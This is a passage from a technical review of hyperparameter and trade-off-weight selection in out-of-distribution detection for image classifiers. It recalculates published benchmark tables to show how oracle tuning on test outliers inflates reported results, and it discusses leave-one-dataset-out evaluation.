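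In Kim and Yoon's sweep for ResNet-50, AUROC was highest at α = 0.05, where it reached 92.75%, and was within 0.2 points of that at 0.02 and 0.07. If the curve is smooth, choosing the geometric mean of 0.02 and 0.07, about 0.037, lowers AUROC on the tuning data by at most about 0.2 points. The weight can then almost double or halve before it leaves that range, whereas doubling 0.05 makes the detector slightly worse than it is without the second term.

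Cawley and Talbot's experiments suggest that the exact position on a plateau matters little. They tuned two settings on each of 100 random validation sets and got different values each time. But with 256 points per set, most of the values lay along the bottom of a "broad valley" and generalised well.

The method loses performance when the true optimum is narrow. Its result can also depend on the range of weights tested. If performance is still level at the largest weight, the apparent middle of the level region depends on where the developer stopped.

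### The one-standard-error rule

The one-standard-error rule selects the simplest model whose result is within one standard error of the best. R Documentation's *oneSE* traces the rule to Breiman and colleagues (1984) and notes that it assumes the models can be ordered from simplest to most complex. For a trade-off weight, the natural order starts at zero, where the extra term disappears, so the rule selects the smallest weight whose result is within one standard error of the best. When a developer adds two equally established scores, neither is the simpler starting point, so the rule does not clearly apply.

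Suppose the five-seed averages are 87.0% at α = 0, 87.9% at 0.01, 88.5% at 0.02, 88.9% at 0.05 and 88.6% at 0.1. The values at 0.02 and 0.05 come from the table of paired results. The best average has a standard error of 0.58 points, so the cut-off is about 88.3% and the rule selects α = 0.02. This loses 0.4 points, a difference that the paired comparison showed to be real. With the standard error of the paired difference, 0.09 points, the rule would select α = 0.05.

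The standard error can also be badly wrong. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule on regression models tuned by cross-validation. The usual formula gave more than twice the true variability in some simulations and less than half in others, partly because cross-validation folds share training data. Separate seeds avoid that problem, but a standard deviation estimated from five runs is still typically off by about a third.

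In the same study, the rule was often better at identifying which variables belonged in a model but worse at prediction. On Boston house prices, the setting with the lowest cross-validation error predicted better than the rule's choice in about 52% to 57% of 500 random splits. On gene-expression data, it did so in 56% to 59%. Detection is closer to prediction than to finding the right variables, so a developer who only wants the best detector has little reason to use the rule. The rule makes more sense for a training weight when a smaller λ protects ID accuracy, because that benefit may justify losing some detection performance.

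## Choosing the weight on the benchmark that reports the result

Even a real peak can lead to a misleading benchmark result if researchers find it on the same data they use to report results. Choosing a setting by its score on the reporting set is called oracle selection, because only an oracle could know which setting will suit outliers that have not yet appeared.

### The rule about oracle selection

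The term comes from research on domain generalization, where a classifier trained on some kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, has to recognise the same classes in another kind, such as sketches. Developers there also lack validation data that resemble the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complain that some researchers don't explain how they chose their settings, so readers can't rule out that the test data influenced the choice. They argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its creators specify how to choose its settings.

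Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still allow researchers to evaluate incomplete algorithms by oracle selection, because such algorithms may be useful steps towards better ones. But researchers should label the results as oracle results and state how they limited access to the test data, since without a limit they could train on it. In their own experiments, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 settings per algorithm and trained every model for a fixed number of steps to prevent early stopping based on the test data. An oracle result can be too high, because the choice used the test data, or too low, because 20 attempts may miss a good setting. Comparing it with a baseline tuned without an oracle is invalid.

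Lee and Kang write that OOD detection has not adopted this rule.

### A worked example

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, present a detector for which the rule makes a difference. It uses CLIP, the model that matches images to text, and needs no training images. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another, matches a batch of test images to the names of the ID classes. The familiarity score of an image x is

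S(x) = α · S(sem)(x) + (1 − α) · S(dist)(x)

The first score is the largest share of the image that the matching assigns to any one class name. The second is higher when the overall match is closer.

Liu and colleagues write that they "dynamically determine the optimal" α for each OOD dataset. With ImageNet as the ID data, they report a mean FPR95 of 23.65%, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel, a rival that also uses CLIP and adds a large collection of words unrelated to the ID classes. FPR95 here is the share of outliers accepted. They also publish the results for 11 values of α, from which the means in the last column follow:

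| α | Plants (%) | SUN scenes (%) | Places scenes (%) | Textures (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.45 | 18.45 | 27.43 | 60.67 | 29.25 |
| 0.1 | 8.65 | 16.65 | 27.37 | 54.40 | 26.77 |
| 0.2 | 8.10 | 16.18 | 27.44 | 49.27 | 25.25 |
| 0.3 | 7.91 | 16.47 | 28.28 | 46.81 | 24.87 |
| 0.4 | 8.05 | 17.00 | 29.22 | 44.73 | 24.75 |
| 0.5 | 8.22 | 17.83 | 30.31 | 43.95 | 25.08 |
| 0.6 | 8.53 | 18.63 | 31.28 | 43.07 | 25.38 |
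| 0.7 | 8.84 | 19.35 | 32.60 | 42.85 | 25.91 |
| 0.8 | 9.25 | 20.23 | 33.75 | 42.77 | 26.50 |
| 0.9 | 9.79 | 21.20 | 34.74 | 43.05 | 27.20 |
| 1 | 10.44 | 22.07 | 35.83 | 43.19 | 27.88 |

For their main result, Liu and colleagues used α = 0.3 for the plants, 0.2 for SUN, 0 for Places and 0.6 for the textures:

(7.91 + 16.18 + 27.43 + 43.07) / 4 = 23.65

No single detector achieves this figure. A detector in use has no information about which dataset an image would belong to, so it has to score every image with the same α. The best single value, which also comes from the test results, is 0.4. It gives a mean of 24.75%, which reduces the lead over NegLabel from 1.75 points to 0.65.

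Leave-one-dataset-out selection avoids this by choosing α on three of the datasets and measuring FPR95 on the fourth. With the plants left out, the mean of the other three is 30.52% at α = 0.3, 30.32% at 0.4 and 30.70% at 0.5, so the choice is 0.4. Its FPR95 on the plants is 8.05%. Repeating this for every dataset gives:

| Dataset left out | α chosen on the other three | FPR95 at that α (%) | FPR95 reported (%) | NegLabel (%) |
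|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 0.4 | 8.05 | 7.91 | 1.91 |
| SUN scenes | 0.4 | 17.00 | 16.18 | 20.53 |
| Places scenes | 0.4 | 29.22 | 27.43 | 35.59 |
| Textures | 0.2 | 49.27 | 43.07 | 43.56 |
| Mean | | 25.89 | 23.65 | 25.40 |

The new mean is (8.05 + 17.00 + 29.22 + 49.27) / 4 = 25.89%, so the lead over NegLabel disappears. More than two thirds of the change comes from the textures. A small α works best on the plants and scenes and a large one on the textures, so a developer who had seen only plants and scenes would have chosen too small an α for the textures. The lead also disappears when measured by AUROC. The reported mean is 94.49%, against 94.21% for NegLabel, but leave-one-dataset-out selection by AUROC gives about 93.9%.

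These leave-one-dataset-out figures come from recalculating the published table, not from a new experiment. The table's values of α are 0.1 apart, but a finer grid would probably not help much with the textures. The mean FPR95 on the other three datasets is 17.56% at α = 0.1, 17.24% at 0.2 and 17.55% at 0.3, which suggests a minimum very close to 0.2. There are also only four datasets, two of which contain scenes, so another collection could lead to different choices. NegLabel has settings too, and if its creators tuned them on the same datasets, its 25.40% is also too low. The recalculation therefore removes the evidence for a lead on this benchmark, but does not show that NegLabel is better.

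It also leaves in place another setting that Liu and colleagues chose on the same four datasets, ε, which controls how strictly the matching follows the lowest cost. They tried 11 values and chose 90. Mean FPR95 was 33.20% at ε = 50 but between 23.44% and 23.66% for every value tried from 90 to 120, so the exact choice matters little in that range.

On the other hand, they did not use every advantage that the test data offered. They kept the standard prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, even though another prompt they tried lowered mean FPR95 to 21.37%. They also report a larger lead on harder tasks that use subsets of ImageNet. With 100 classes as ID data and ten others as outliers, their method's FPR95 was 22.60%, against 40.20% for NegLabel. They report no sweep of α for this pair, but for a poor choice to erase the 17.6-point gap, α would have to affect FPR95 about as much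 as it does for the textures over the whole range from 0 to 1.

Liu and colleagues follow part of the rule. They disclose how they chose α and mark the chosen values in their sweep, and their 11 values per dataset are below the limit of 20. But their main comparison lists 23.65% beside the competing methods' results without a disclaimer. Their claim that the detector needs no auxiliary datasets is true only of computing the score, because choosing α this way requires labelled outliers from every test set.

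### How common the practice has been

Oracle selection has a long history in the neighbouring field of anomaly detection, where detectors learn what is normal without class labels. Ding and colleagues, who proposed the hyper-ensemble, list how 11 well-known deep detectors from 2017 to 2020 got their settings:

| How researchers chose the settings | Detectors |
|---|---|
| Best value of at least one setting on the test data, others fixed | RDA, DeepSVDD, GANomaly |
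| Some settings tuned on a tenth of the test data | HRN, NeuTraL |
| Some settings tuned on validation data | DROCC |
| Fixed values | RandNet, DAGMM, AnoGAN, EGBAD, GOAD |

GANomaly's weights on the three terms of its training loss were chosen on test data. The five detectors with fixed values may have the same problem, because Ding and colleagues found it unclear how researchers had chosen such values. Ding and colleagues also ran DeepSVDD and GANomaly with many settings, and the average result was below the originally published one. Choosing settings on the test data would produce that gap, but so would using a sensible default.

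In their 2021 workshop paper *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*, Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues reviewed a larger group of anomaly detection papers. They cite 27 that use default settings and 11 that report the best result for each dataset, for a total of 36 because two papers appear in both groups. The lists show that oracle selection was a familiar practice, but not exactly how common it was, because neither is a random sample.

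Researchers initially tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on data from each test source. This was less extreme than oracle selection, which uses the test images themselves, but in both cases the researchers knew which outliers the detector would face.

Reusing validation data can also affect the ID side. Macêdo and colleagues objected to tuning Generalized ODIN on ID test images. They believe Hsu and colleagues should have taken the validation images out of the training set instead, which would presumably have lowered both classification accuracy and detection performance. Neither group measured the effect. With only six candidate values and thousands of images, it was probably small compared with the effect of choosing α separately for every outlier dataset.

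A researcher who uses substitute outliers could still make an oracle selection by choosing the noise strength based on the test results. Mondal and colleagues point out that, in practice, developers rarely have a test set to maximise performance on.

### How the selection method changes the ranking

If every method gained equally from oracle selection, the reported figures would be too high but the ranking would be right. Soenen and colleagues tested this with six classical anomaly detectors on 16 datasets, most of them tables of measurements rather than images. They compared four ways of choosing the settings:

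- Peak: the best settings for each dataset, according to its labels.
- Best default: the one combination with the best average over all datasets.
- Out of the box: the values recommended in the literature.
- Tuned: the best settings on a small labelled part of each dataset, with performance measured on a separate part.

In the OT-DETECTOR example, the reported 23.65% is a peak result and the 24.75% at α = 0.4 is a best-default result. The table gives each detector's average AUROC, with its place in brackets. The places are based on average rank over the datasets, so they don't always match the order of the average AUROCs.

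| Detector | Peak | Best default | Out of the box | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 88% (1) | 84% (1) | 82% (1) | 85% (1) |
| CBLOF | 87% (2) | 83% (2) | 80% (3) | 80% (5) |
| One-class SVM | 88% (3) | 80% (6) | 77% (6) | 75% (6) |
| LOF | 87% (4) | 81% (4) | 77% (5) | 82% (4) |
| KNN | 86% (5) | 83% (3) | 82% (2) | 84% (2) |
| HBOS | 83% (6) | 80% (5) | 80% (4) | 81% (3) |

Isolation forest, which flags points that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest, came first every time, but the order below it changed a lot. CBLOF, which is based on clusters, was second at its peak but fifth after realistic tuning, while KNN rose from fifth to second. The one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the normal data, fell from third to last. Without isolation forest, CBLOF would have ranked first on peak performance and KNN after tuning.

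The number of settings tried may be part of the reason, since the best of many results tends to look better than the best of a few. CBLOF's grid contained 4,320 combinations, while HBOS's contained 20.

Another reason is that some detectors are hard to tune, because settings that looked good on the labelled validation data could fail on the test data. Averaged over the datasets, the difference in average AUROC between the validation and test data was 3.3 points for HBOS, 10.9 for CBLOF and 16.4 for the one-class SVM.

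The validation sets were very small. Soenen and colleagues made them just large enough to distinguish a typical detector from random guessing. If a validation set has V items and a share γ of them are anomalies, the AUROC of random guessing is roughly normal, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of

(V + 1) / (12 · γ · (1 − γ) · V²)

If 5% of items are anomalies and a detector's AUROC is 80%, 54 items, about three of them anomalies, are enough to show at the 5% significance level that the detector beats random guessing. With so few anomalies, the AUROC of random guessing has a standard deviation of 18 points, so a set this small is little help in choosing between two good settings. With 250 items, CBLOF and the one-class SVM also reached about their best-default performance.

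Even so, these developers had an easier task than those who tune an OOD detector, because their validation anomalies came from the same dataset as the test anomalies. Tuning is likely to fall even further short of peak performance when the outliers come from an unknown source.

### Legitimate uses of oracle values

A sweep on the test data does no harm if researchers use it only to describe how a method behaves. Bitterwolf and colleagues put their sweep over λ in an appendix and used λ = 1 throughout their main results. For Outlier Exposure, choosing the best λ for each ID dataset would have lowered mean FPR95 by 0.86 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 points on CIFAR-100, but they did not claim these gains. Their sweep can still show how sensitive a method is to λ, for example that a small λ is risky on CIFAR-100. The sweep in *OT-DETECTOR* can likewise show that textures need more weight on the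 first score. The only problem is that the paper also used the best values from the sweep in its main comparison.

A flat sweep can be evidence that a weight was not chosen on the test outliers. Macêdo and colleagues train a network with its logits multiplied by a constant, which they remove before using the network. They chose 10 because it made the network's class probabilities about as evenly spread as possible during training, a criterion that requires no outliers. Average AUROC on the test outliers was roughly stable from 10 upwards, so they could have gained little by choosing the constant on those outliers.

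Oracle values can also measure how well a method could perform with better tuning. Soenen and colleagues describe peak performance as a measure of this potential. The one-class SVM equalled isolation forest at its peak, which justifies looking for better ways to tune it but not using it today. A method that does badly even with oracle values is probably not worth tuning. A fair comparison of potential requires oracle values and a similarly thorough search for every method.

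Researchers may also use oracle tuning only for the competing detectors. Lee and Kang do this when they compare four detectors with VarRatio, which has no constant to tune. For each network, they choose the four detectors' settings using the test outliers. They mark these detectors with a star, in line with the rule about disclaimers. The table gives average AUROC.

| Detector | Oracle setting | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
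|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | exponent | 86.01 | 77.77 |
| ViM | number of main directions | 85.47 | 79.30 |
| KNN | number of neighbours | 84.21 | 79.37 |
| ReAct | clipping percentile | 82.19 | 78.38 |
| VarRatio | none | 89.08 | 80.74 |

VarRatio leads the best of the four baselines by 3.1 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. Oracle selection can't explain this lead, because it helped the baselines. Lee and Kang conclude that a baseline that loses under these conditions "loses under any protocol". This is slightly too strong, because the grids were finite, and a separate setting for every outlier dataset, as in *OT-DETECTOR*, could have raised the baselines' scores further.

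On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, GEN had an AUROC of 78.94%, compared with 76.54% for VarRatio. This comparison alone can't show that GEN is better in practice, because GEN had an advantage that a developer wouldn't have. The untuned softmax baseline also beat VarRatio there, which is better evidence of a weakness in VarRatio.

Searching widely can also be reasonable when the aim is to study a phenomenon rather than to rank detectors. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined whether detectors find unfamiliar objects more easily when these look like the part of the image the classifier relies on. In photographs of skin lesions, for example, red ink resembles the lesion and black ink does not. They tested 40 detectors with 3,795 settings in total and, for each type of artefact, reported the setting with the highest average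 AUROC over 25 training runs.

For example, when the Mahalanobis detector was applied at every layer of a ResNet-18, red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers, but not all. A researcher who had tested only one of the exceptions would have missed the effect. The wide search therefore supports the conclusion that the effect is common but depends on the layer. When the colour was dissimilar, AUROC across the two real sets of skin images fell by an average of 7.1 points for detectors based on hidden features, but only 1.5 points for those based on confidence.

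The search is less suitable for ranking the 40 detectors. On the ResNet-18, it could choose from 330 settings for KNN, 66 for the Mahalanobis detector and one for the softmax baseline. Detectors with more settings may also score higher by chance, since only 22 images contained red ink alone. Averaging over 25 training runs does not help with this, because every run used the same 22 images. The effect does not depend on those images alone, as it also appeared for most detectors with coloured charts, where 947 images had a colour similar to the lesions and 1,186 a dissimilar one.

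A hospital could not expect to match the reported AUROCs, because it would have to choose a layer before knowing which artefacts would appear. Anthony and colleagues note from earlier work that the best layer for detecting one artefact with the Mahalanobis detector can be the worst for another.

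## How much of a tuned gain survives on an unseen outlier dataset

The finding that OT-DETECTOR loses its lead under leave-one-dataset-out selection comes from one paper and four datasets. To measure how much tuned detectors lose in general, researchers have to test many detectors and networks, keeping the tuning outliers separate from the test outliers. They also have to choose how strict that separation should be. From least to most strict, the two sets can contain different images from the same dataset, different classes, or different datasets.

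### Separating tuning from testing

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, use three datasets instead of two. Their procedure, OD-test, dates from 2018 and works as follows:

1. Train the detector's underlying model on ID data.
2. Choose the detector's settings, including its threshold, to separate held-out ID images from one outlier dataset as well as possible.
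3. Measure how accurately the detector separates new ID images from a different outlier dataset.
4. Repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

In-distribution images and outliers count equally, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Seven image collections and two kinds of noise gave 308 combinations of three datasets. For comparison, Shafaei and colleagues ran the usual test, in which the tuning and test outliers come from the same dataset, on 46 pairs.

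The largest drop came from the most flexible method, a network trained directly to tell ID images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but averaged only 68% accuracy on a third dataset. In general, accuracy dropped more for methods with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied image collections, but still averaged below 80% accuracy.

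Some of these losses may come from the threshold rather than the ranking of inputs. Suppose ID images have a confidence of about 0.9 and the tuning outliers about 0.3. Any threshold between the two separates them. If the new outliers have a confidence of 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 catches all of them and a threshold of 0.6 catches none, although the ranking is the same. Developers can avoid this by setting the threshold on ID data, as most do, so OD-test somewhat understates the performance of detectors that have little else to tune.

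In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues specify which outliers to use for tuning. They object to earlier work, including the papers on ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, that tuned on test samples and so risked overly optimistic results. The tuning outliers are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues chose them so that no class appears in both the tuning and the test outliers.

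However, the remaining images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O are also test sets in the same benchmark. Different classes from one collection can still share a typical resolution, framing and selection method, so a detector tuned on some classes may have an advantage on others. This affects one of five outlier datasets for ImageNet and one of six for CIFAR-100, because the other test sets come from different collections.

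*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) applies the idea of separate classes to cross-validation. It splits ID data into folds with the same mix of classes, and splits outliers into groups of whole classes. With five folds, a detector that uses outliers in training trains on four ID folds and four outlier groups, and is tested on the remaining fold and group. Each group is used for testing once.

When classes form a hierarchy, the method also keeps the split from being too easy or unfair. If a network learns to recognise spaniels and labradors, a test whose outliers are all birds is too easy, so some outliers should be other breeds of dog. But if "dog" itself is an ID class, every breed should appear in training, or the detector may flag an unfamiliar breed that it should accept.

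The framework's evaluation compared several detectors in many experiments and recorded which differences were statistically significant. Cross-validation found nearly the same differences, with an agreement score of up to 9.86 out of 10. This is good evidence that cross-validation is an efficient way to compare detectors on a given pair of datasets. It is weak evidence about performance on unseen sources, because in most of the pairs all the outlier groups come from one collection. For instance, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and textures as the outliers, a detector might be trained on striped textures and tested on woven ones from the same set of photographs.

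### How the tuning dataset changes the ranking

The ranking of detectors could change when Mondal and colleagues changed the tuning dataset. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) had earlier found the same instability in ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*. They followed OD-test but measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so any variation they found must come from how the detectors rank inputs.

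The dataset used to tune the Mahalanobis detector greatly affected its average AUROC on the other datasets. No tuning dataset was best for every kind of outlier, so a developer would have had to know which kind to expect. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, tuning on scene photographs or Gaussian noise was among the best options for detecting resized Tiny ImageNet images, whereas tuning on handwritten digits or printed letters was best for detecting pictures of clothing.

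Techapanurak and colleagues propose a detector with nothing to tune. Its network computes the cosine of the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, and the detector treats an image as a likely outlier if its largest cosine is small. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with resized Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 97.82% after tuning on images from the outlier dataset, against 95.84% for the cosine detector. When the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on one outlier dataset and tested on another, the cosine detector consistently did better.

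Outlier data may still have influenced the cosine detector's design. Training multiplies the cosines by a scale factor, and the best fixed factor was 32 for CIFAR-10 but 64 for CIFAR-100. At 128, AUROC was 94.82% for CIFAR-100 but 62.02% for CIFAR-10. Techapanurak and colleagues let the network predict the factor, so nobody has to choose it. But they also removed weight decay from the last layer, which raised AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 91.30% to 95.84% on resized Tiny ImageNet, one of their test sets. On the Wide ResNet, the cosine version also lowered ID accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.04% to 78.53%.

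### Measuring the inflation

*Dataset identity, not novelty*, the 2026 paper in which Lee and Kang introduce VarRatio, measures directly how much of a tuned gain disappears on an unseen dataset. They divide the ID images and every outlier dataset into two halves, one for fitting and one for testing. Then they fit each detector in two ways:

- Same-dataset fitting uses outliers from the first half of the dataset that supplies the test outliers.
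- Leave-one-dataset-out fitting uses the first halves of all the *other* outlier datasets.

Both versions use the same ID images for fitting and the same images for testing. Neither is fitted on its own test images, so both would pass the usual check for memorised images. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC between the two versions, averaged over the outlier datasets, the *inflation*.

For a linear fit on all the features of an ImageNet network, the inflation was 15.13 points on SSB-hard and 7.61 on NINCO, the two near-OOD datasets. It was 3.76 on plant photographs, 7.03 on textures and 2.76 on OpenImage-O. The average is

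(15.13 + 7.61 + 3.76 + 7.03 + 2.76) / 5 = 7.26

Lee and Kang repeated this with increasingly flexible fits on 11 public ImageNet networks and on six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times. The least flexible fit tunes only α, the weight on the variance of the class distances in MahaVar. The next combines 13 scores, such as distances to classes and measures of confidence. The most flexible linear fit gives every feature its own weight. The table shows AUROC in per cent and inflation in percentage points.

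| What the fit chooses | ImageNet: reported | ImageNet: left out | ImageNet: inflation | CIFAR-100: reported | CIFAR-100: left out | CIFAR-100: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 |
| α, on the designated tuning dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | −0.02 | 80.74 | 80.73 | +0.01 |
| α, on the test outliers' own dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | +0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | +1.53 |
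| Weights on 13 scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | +1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | +4.80 |
| A network on the same 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | +3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | +7.85 |
| Weights on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | +7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | +19.82 |

The last row shows how misleading a test on new images from the outlier dataset used for tuning can be. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on all features beats VarRatio by almost 14 points in that test but is about six points worse on unseen datasets. The difference is even larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. On ImageNet, the same fit accepts 4.98% of outliers from the tuning dataset but 35.32% of those from an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, the share rises from 26.20% to 79.84%.

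However, a detector with a heavily inflated score can still be good. The fit with weights on all features has the highest AUROC in the table on unseen ImageNet outliers. A developer with four varied outlier datasets might do well to use it, provided they ignore the inflated 98.91%. Lee and Kang's claim that every fit more flexible than a single constant fails is fair for the reported numbers, but too harsh on the detectors themselves.

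### How much a single weight loses

The share of a tuned gain that survives depends on the detector used for comparison. Compared with VarRatio, tuning α on the dataset that supplies the test outliers appears to gain 0.78 points on ImageNet, and 0.26 points remain when the test outliers come from a dataset not used for tuning. On CIFAR-100, the apparent gain is 1.44 points, but the tuned detector does slightly worse than VarRatio on an unseen outlier dataset.

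The weight α looks much more useful when the baseline is the nearest distance alone (α = 0), which has an AUROC of 87.34% on ImageNet and 79.28% on CIFAR-100. (These figures come from the full test sets, but VarRatio's results there differ by at most 0.1 points from those on the halves.) Against that baseline, tuning α appears to gain about 2.6 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on CIFAR-100. Roughly four fifths of the ImageNet gain and about half of the CIFAR-100 gain survive on an unseen outlier dataset. So adding the variance generally helps, but the further improvement from tuning its weight on the right dataset mostly doesn't carry over.

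The loss from using a single weight also varies between networks. Same-dataset tuning inflated results by 0.02 to 1.97 points on ImageNet and by 0.75 to 3.66 on CIFAR-100. Measured by FPR95, the inflation averaged 2.0 points on ImageNet, close to the 2.2 points that OT-DETECTOR lost when α was chosen using other datasets, though the detectors and sets of outliers differ.

Inflation almost disappears when α is chosen on OpenOOD's designated tuning dataset. Lee and Kang conclude that choosing a single number this way is sound practice. The averages support them, but inflation was likely to be close to zero anyway. The designated dataset is also one of the test sets, but the other four for ImageNet and the other five for CIFAR-100 come from other sources, so most of the "reported" figure already measures performance on unseen datasets. If only the shared dataset caused inflation, and by the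 average amount, the expected inflation would be about 0.10 points on ImageNet and 0.26 on CIFAR-100.

On average, α chosen on the single designated dataset did as well as α chosen on all the other test datasets together. A developer with one reasonable outlier dataset may therefore gain little from collecting several more just to set one weight. On the ImageNet networks, the two choices always gave results within 0.28 points of each other, but on one CIFAR-100 architecture, the designated dataset gave a result 1.19 points worse.

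### Recognising a dataset by its nearest classes

The number of parameters can't explain most of the inflation. Lee and Kang fitted models of different sizes to the same 13 scores for ImageNet. Inflation was already 1.94 points for a linear fit with 13 parameters, and it rose to 3.55 points for a network with about 540,000. AUROC on unseen datasets fell slightly, from 90.15% to 89.81%, so the additional parameters improved detection only on the dataset used for fitting.

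What matters more is whether the fit can use the identity of the classes closest to an input. Suppose a network knows cats, dogs and trucks. Outliers from one dataset tend to land near the trucks, and outliers from another near the cats:

| Outlier from | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Distance to trucks | Distances in order of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 70 | 60 | 20 | 20, 60, 70 |
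| Dataset B | 20 | 60 | 70 | 20, 60, 70 |

A detector fitted to dataset A can learn to treat inputs near the trucks as suspicious. This rule works on new images from dataset A but not on dataset B. A detector given only the sorted distances can't learn it, because the last column is the same for both.

Lee and Kang tested this by fitting the same kind of linear detector to sorted and unsorted lists of distances. Both lists contain the same numbers, so the fits have the same number of parameters. Inflation on ImageNet was 3.11 points with sorted distances and 8.33 with unsorted distances. On CIFAR-100, it was 6.83 points with sorted distances and 16.83 with unsorted distances. It was larger with unsorted distances on each of the 17 networks. When they reduced each list to 13 random combinations of its entries, the gap on ImageNet grew, with inflation of 2.27 points for the sorted list and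 11.45 for the unsorted one.

Class information isn't always harmful, however. On unseen ImageNet datasets, the detector with unsorted distances still had the higher average AUROC (90.11% against 88.94%), but on CIFAR-100 it had the lower one (76.12% against 80.02%). The ImageNet order also reversed when Lee and Kang fixed the strength of the penalty on large weights instead of choosing it on part of the fitting data, though the difference in inflation remained under both rules.

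MahaVar's two terms, the nearest distance and the variance of all distances, stay the same when the classes are reordered, so no value of α can make the detector single out one class, such as trucks. This helps to explain why a single α loses so little performance.

### Length and angle

For linear detectors, inflation follows from a simple formula. Each input is a point in feature space, scaled so that the ID data spread equally in every direction. For each outlier dataset, let Δ be the vector from the average ID point to the average outlier, and let ‖Δ‖ be its length. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average of the other datasets' vectors, weighted by their numbers of images.

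A linear detector measures how far an input lies along one direction. If the developer fits it to the test outliers' own dataset, the best direction is along that dataset's arrow, and the gap between the averages of the two groups is ‖Δ‖ standard deviations. If the developer fits it to the other datasets, the detector uses their average arrow instead. The gap is then the part of the first arrow that points the same way, ‖Δ‖ · cos θ. Subtracting one from the other gives

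inflation in d′ = ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

where d′ is the gap in standard deviations, and AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), as before.

For example, suppose ‖Δ‖ is 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 92%. If the angle is 25°, the gap on an unseen dataset is 1.81 and AUROC falls to 90%. If the angle is 60°, the gap is 1 and AUROC falls to 76%. The outliers are equally far from the ID data in both cases, but in the second they lie in a direction the other datasets don't share.

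In Lee and Kang's measurements, the average cosine was 0.910 for inputs that don't depend on the order of the classes and 0.418 for inputs that do. The comparison between 13 scores and 13 random combinations of features shows why this matters. The arrow for the scores was much longer, 1.61 against 0.55, but its cosine was 0.891 against 0.403. The formula gives

1.61 · (1 − 0.891) = 0.18 for the scores

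0.55 · (1 − 0.403) = 0.33 for the random combinations

The measured values were 0.17 and 0.41. Across 274 pairs of ImageNet network and input type, the rank correlation between predicted and measured inflation was 0.973. Measured inflation was usually somewhat smaller than predicted for the most flexible fits and larger than predicted for the least flexible.

Lee and Kang point out that a practitioner can calculate the formula from the data used for fitting, without running the leave-one-dataset-out test. This saves computation but still requires at least two outlier datasets, because the angle compares one with the others. The result describes only those datasets, and a new source of outliers may lie at a quite different angle.

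Flexible fits do better on an unseen outlier dataset when they are tuned on more datasets. On ImageNet with unsorted distances, average AUROC on the unseen dataset was 84.80% after fitting to one other dataset and 90.11% after fitting to four. With sorted distances, it rose only from 88.27% to 88.94%. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, from 67.02% to 76.12% with unsorted distances and from 76.40% to 80.02% with sorted ones. Results were still improving at the largest number of datasets available, which is consistent with Shafaei and colleagues' advice to tune on as wide a variety of outliers as possible.

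### What this means for one trade-off weight

With two scores, the arrow has two components, the gaps δ₁ and δ₂ between outliers and ID inputs on the first and second scores. Choosing α means choosing a direction in the plane of the two scores. If the scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the best choice is again α = δ₂/δ₁.

Suppose that the tuning outliers have gaps of 2 and 1, so α is 0.5. These are the results on three kinds of outlier:

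| Outliers | Gaps (δ₁, δ₂) | Best α | AUROC at the best α (%) | AUROC at α = 0.5 (%) | AUROC of the first score alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning outliers | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 92.1 |
| Similar outliers | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.0 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 85.6 |
| Outliers with a reversed second score | 2.0, −1.0 | −0.5 | 94.3 | 82.9 | 92.1 |

For the similar outliers, α is half of what it should be, but the detector loses only one point. For the last group, the second score rates outliers as *more* familiar than ID inputs, and the same α loses more than 11 points. The detector would have done better without the second score. Something similar happened with MahaVar on CIFAR-10, where the variance term improved detection of handwritten digits but worsened detection of house numbers.

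A weight with low average inflation may therefore still be unsafe for some kinds of outlier. The loss will probably be small if both scores tend to be higher for all plausible outliers. If the second score can change sign, the best α for one dataset may make detection worse on another.

The evidence comes from only one trade-off weight, the α on the variance of distances to classes. Lee and Kang used only linear detectors and one type of network for their fits, and they note that other methods might behave differently. They assume in their formula that in-distribution (ID) data and outliers have the same spread. They tested on two benchmarks and could not vary the random seed of the public ImageNet networks. They also leave open whether α could be set using ID data alone.

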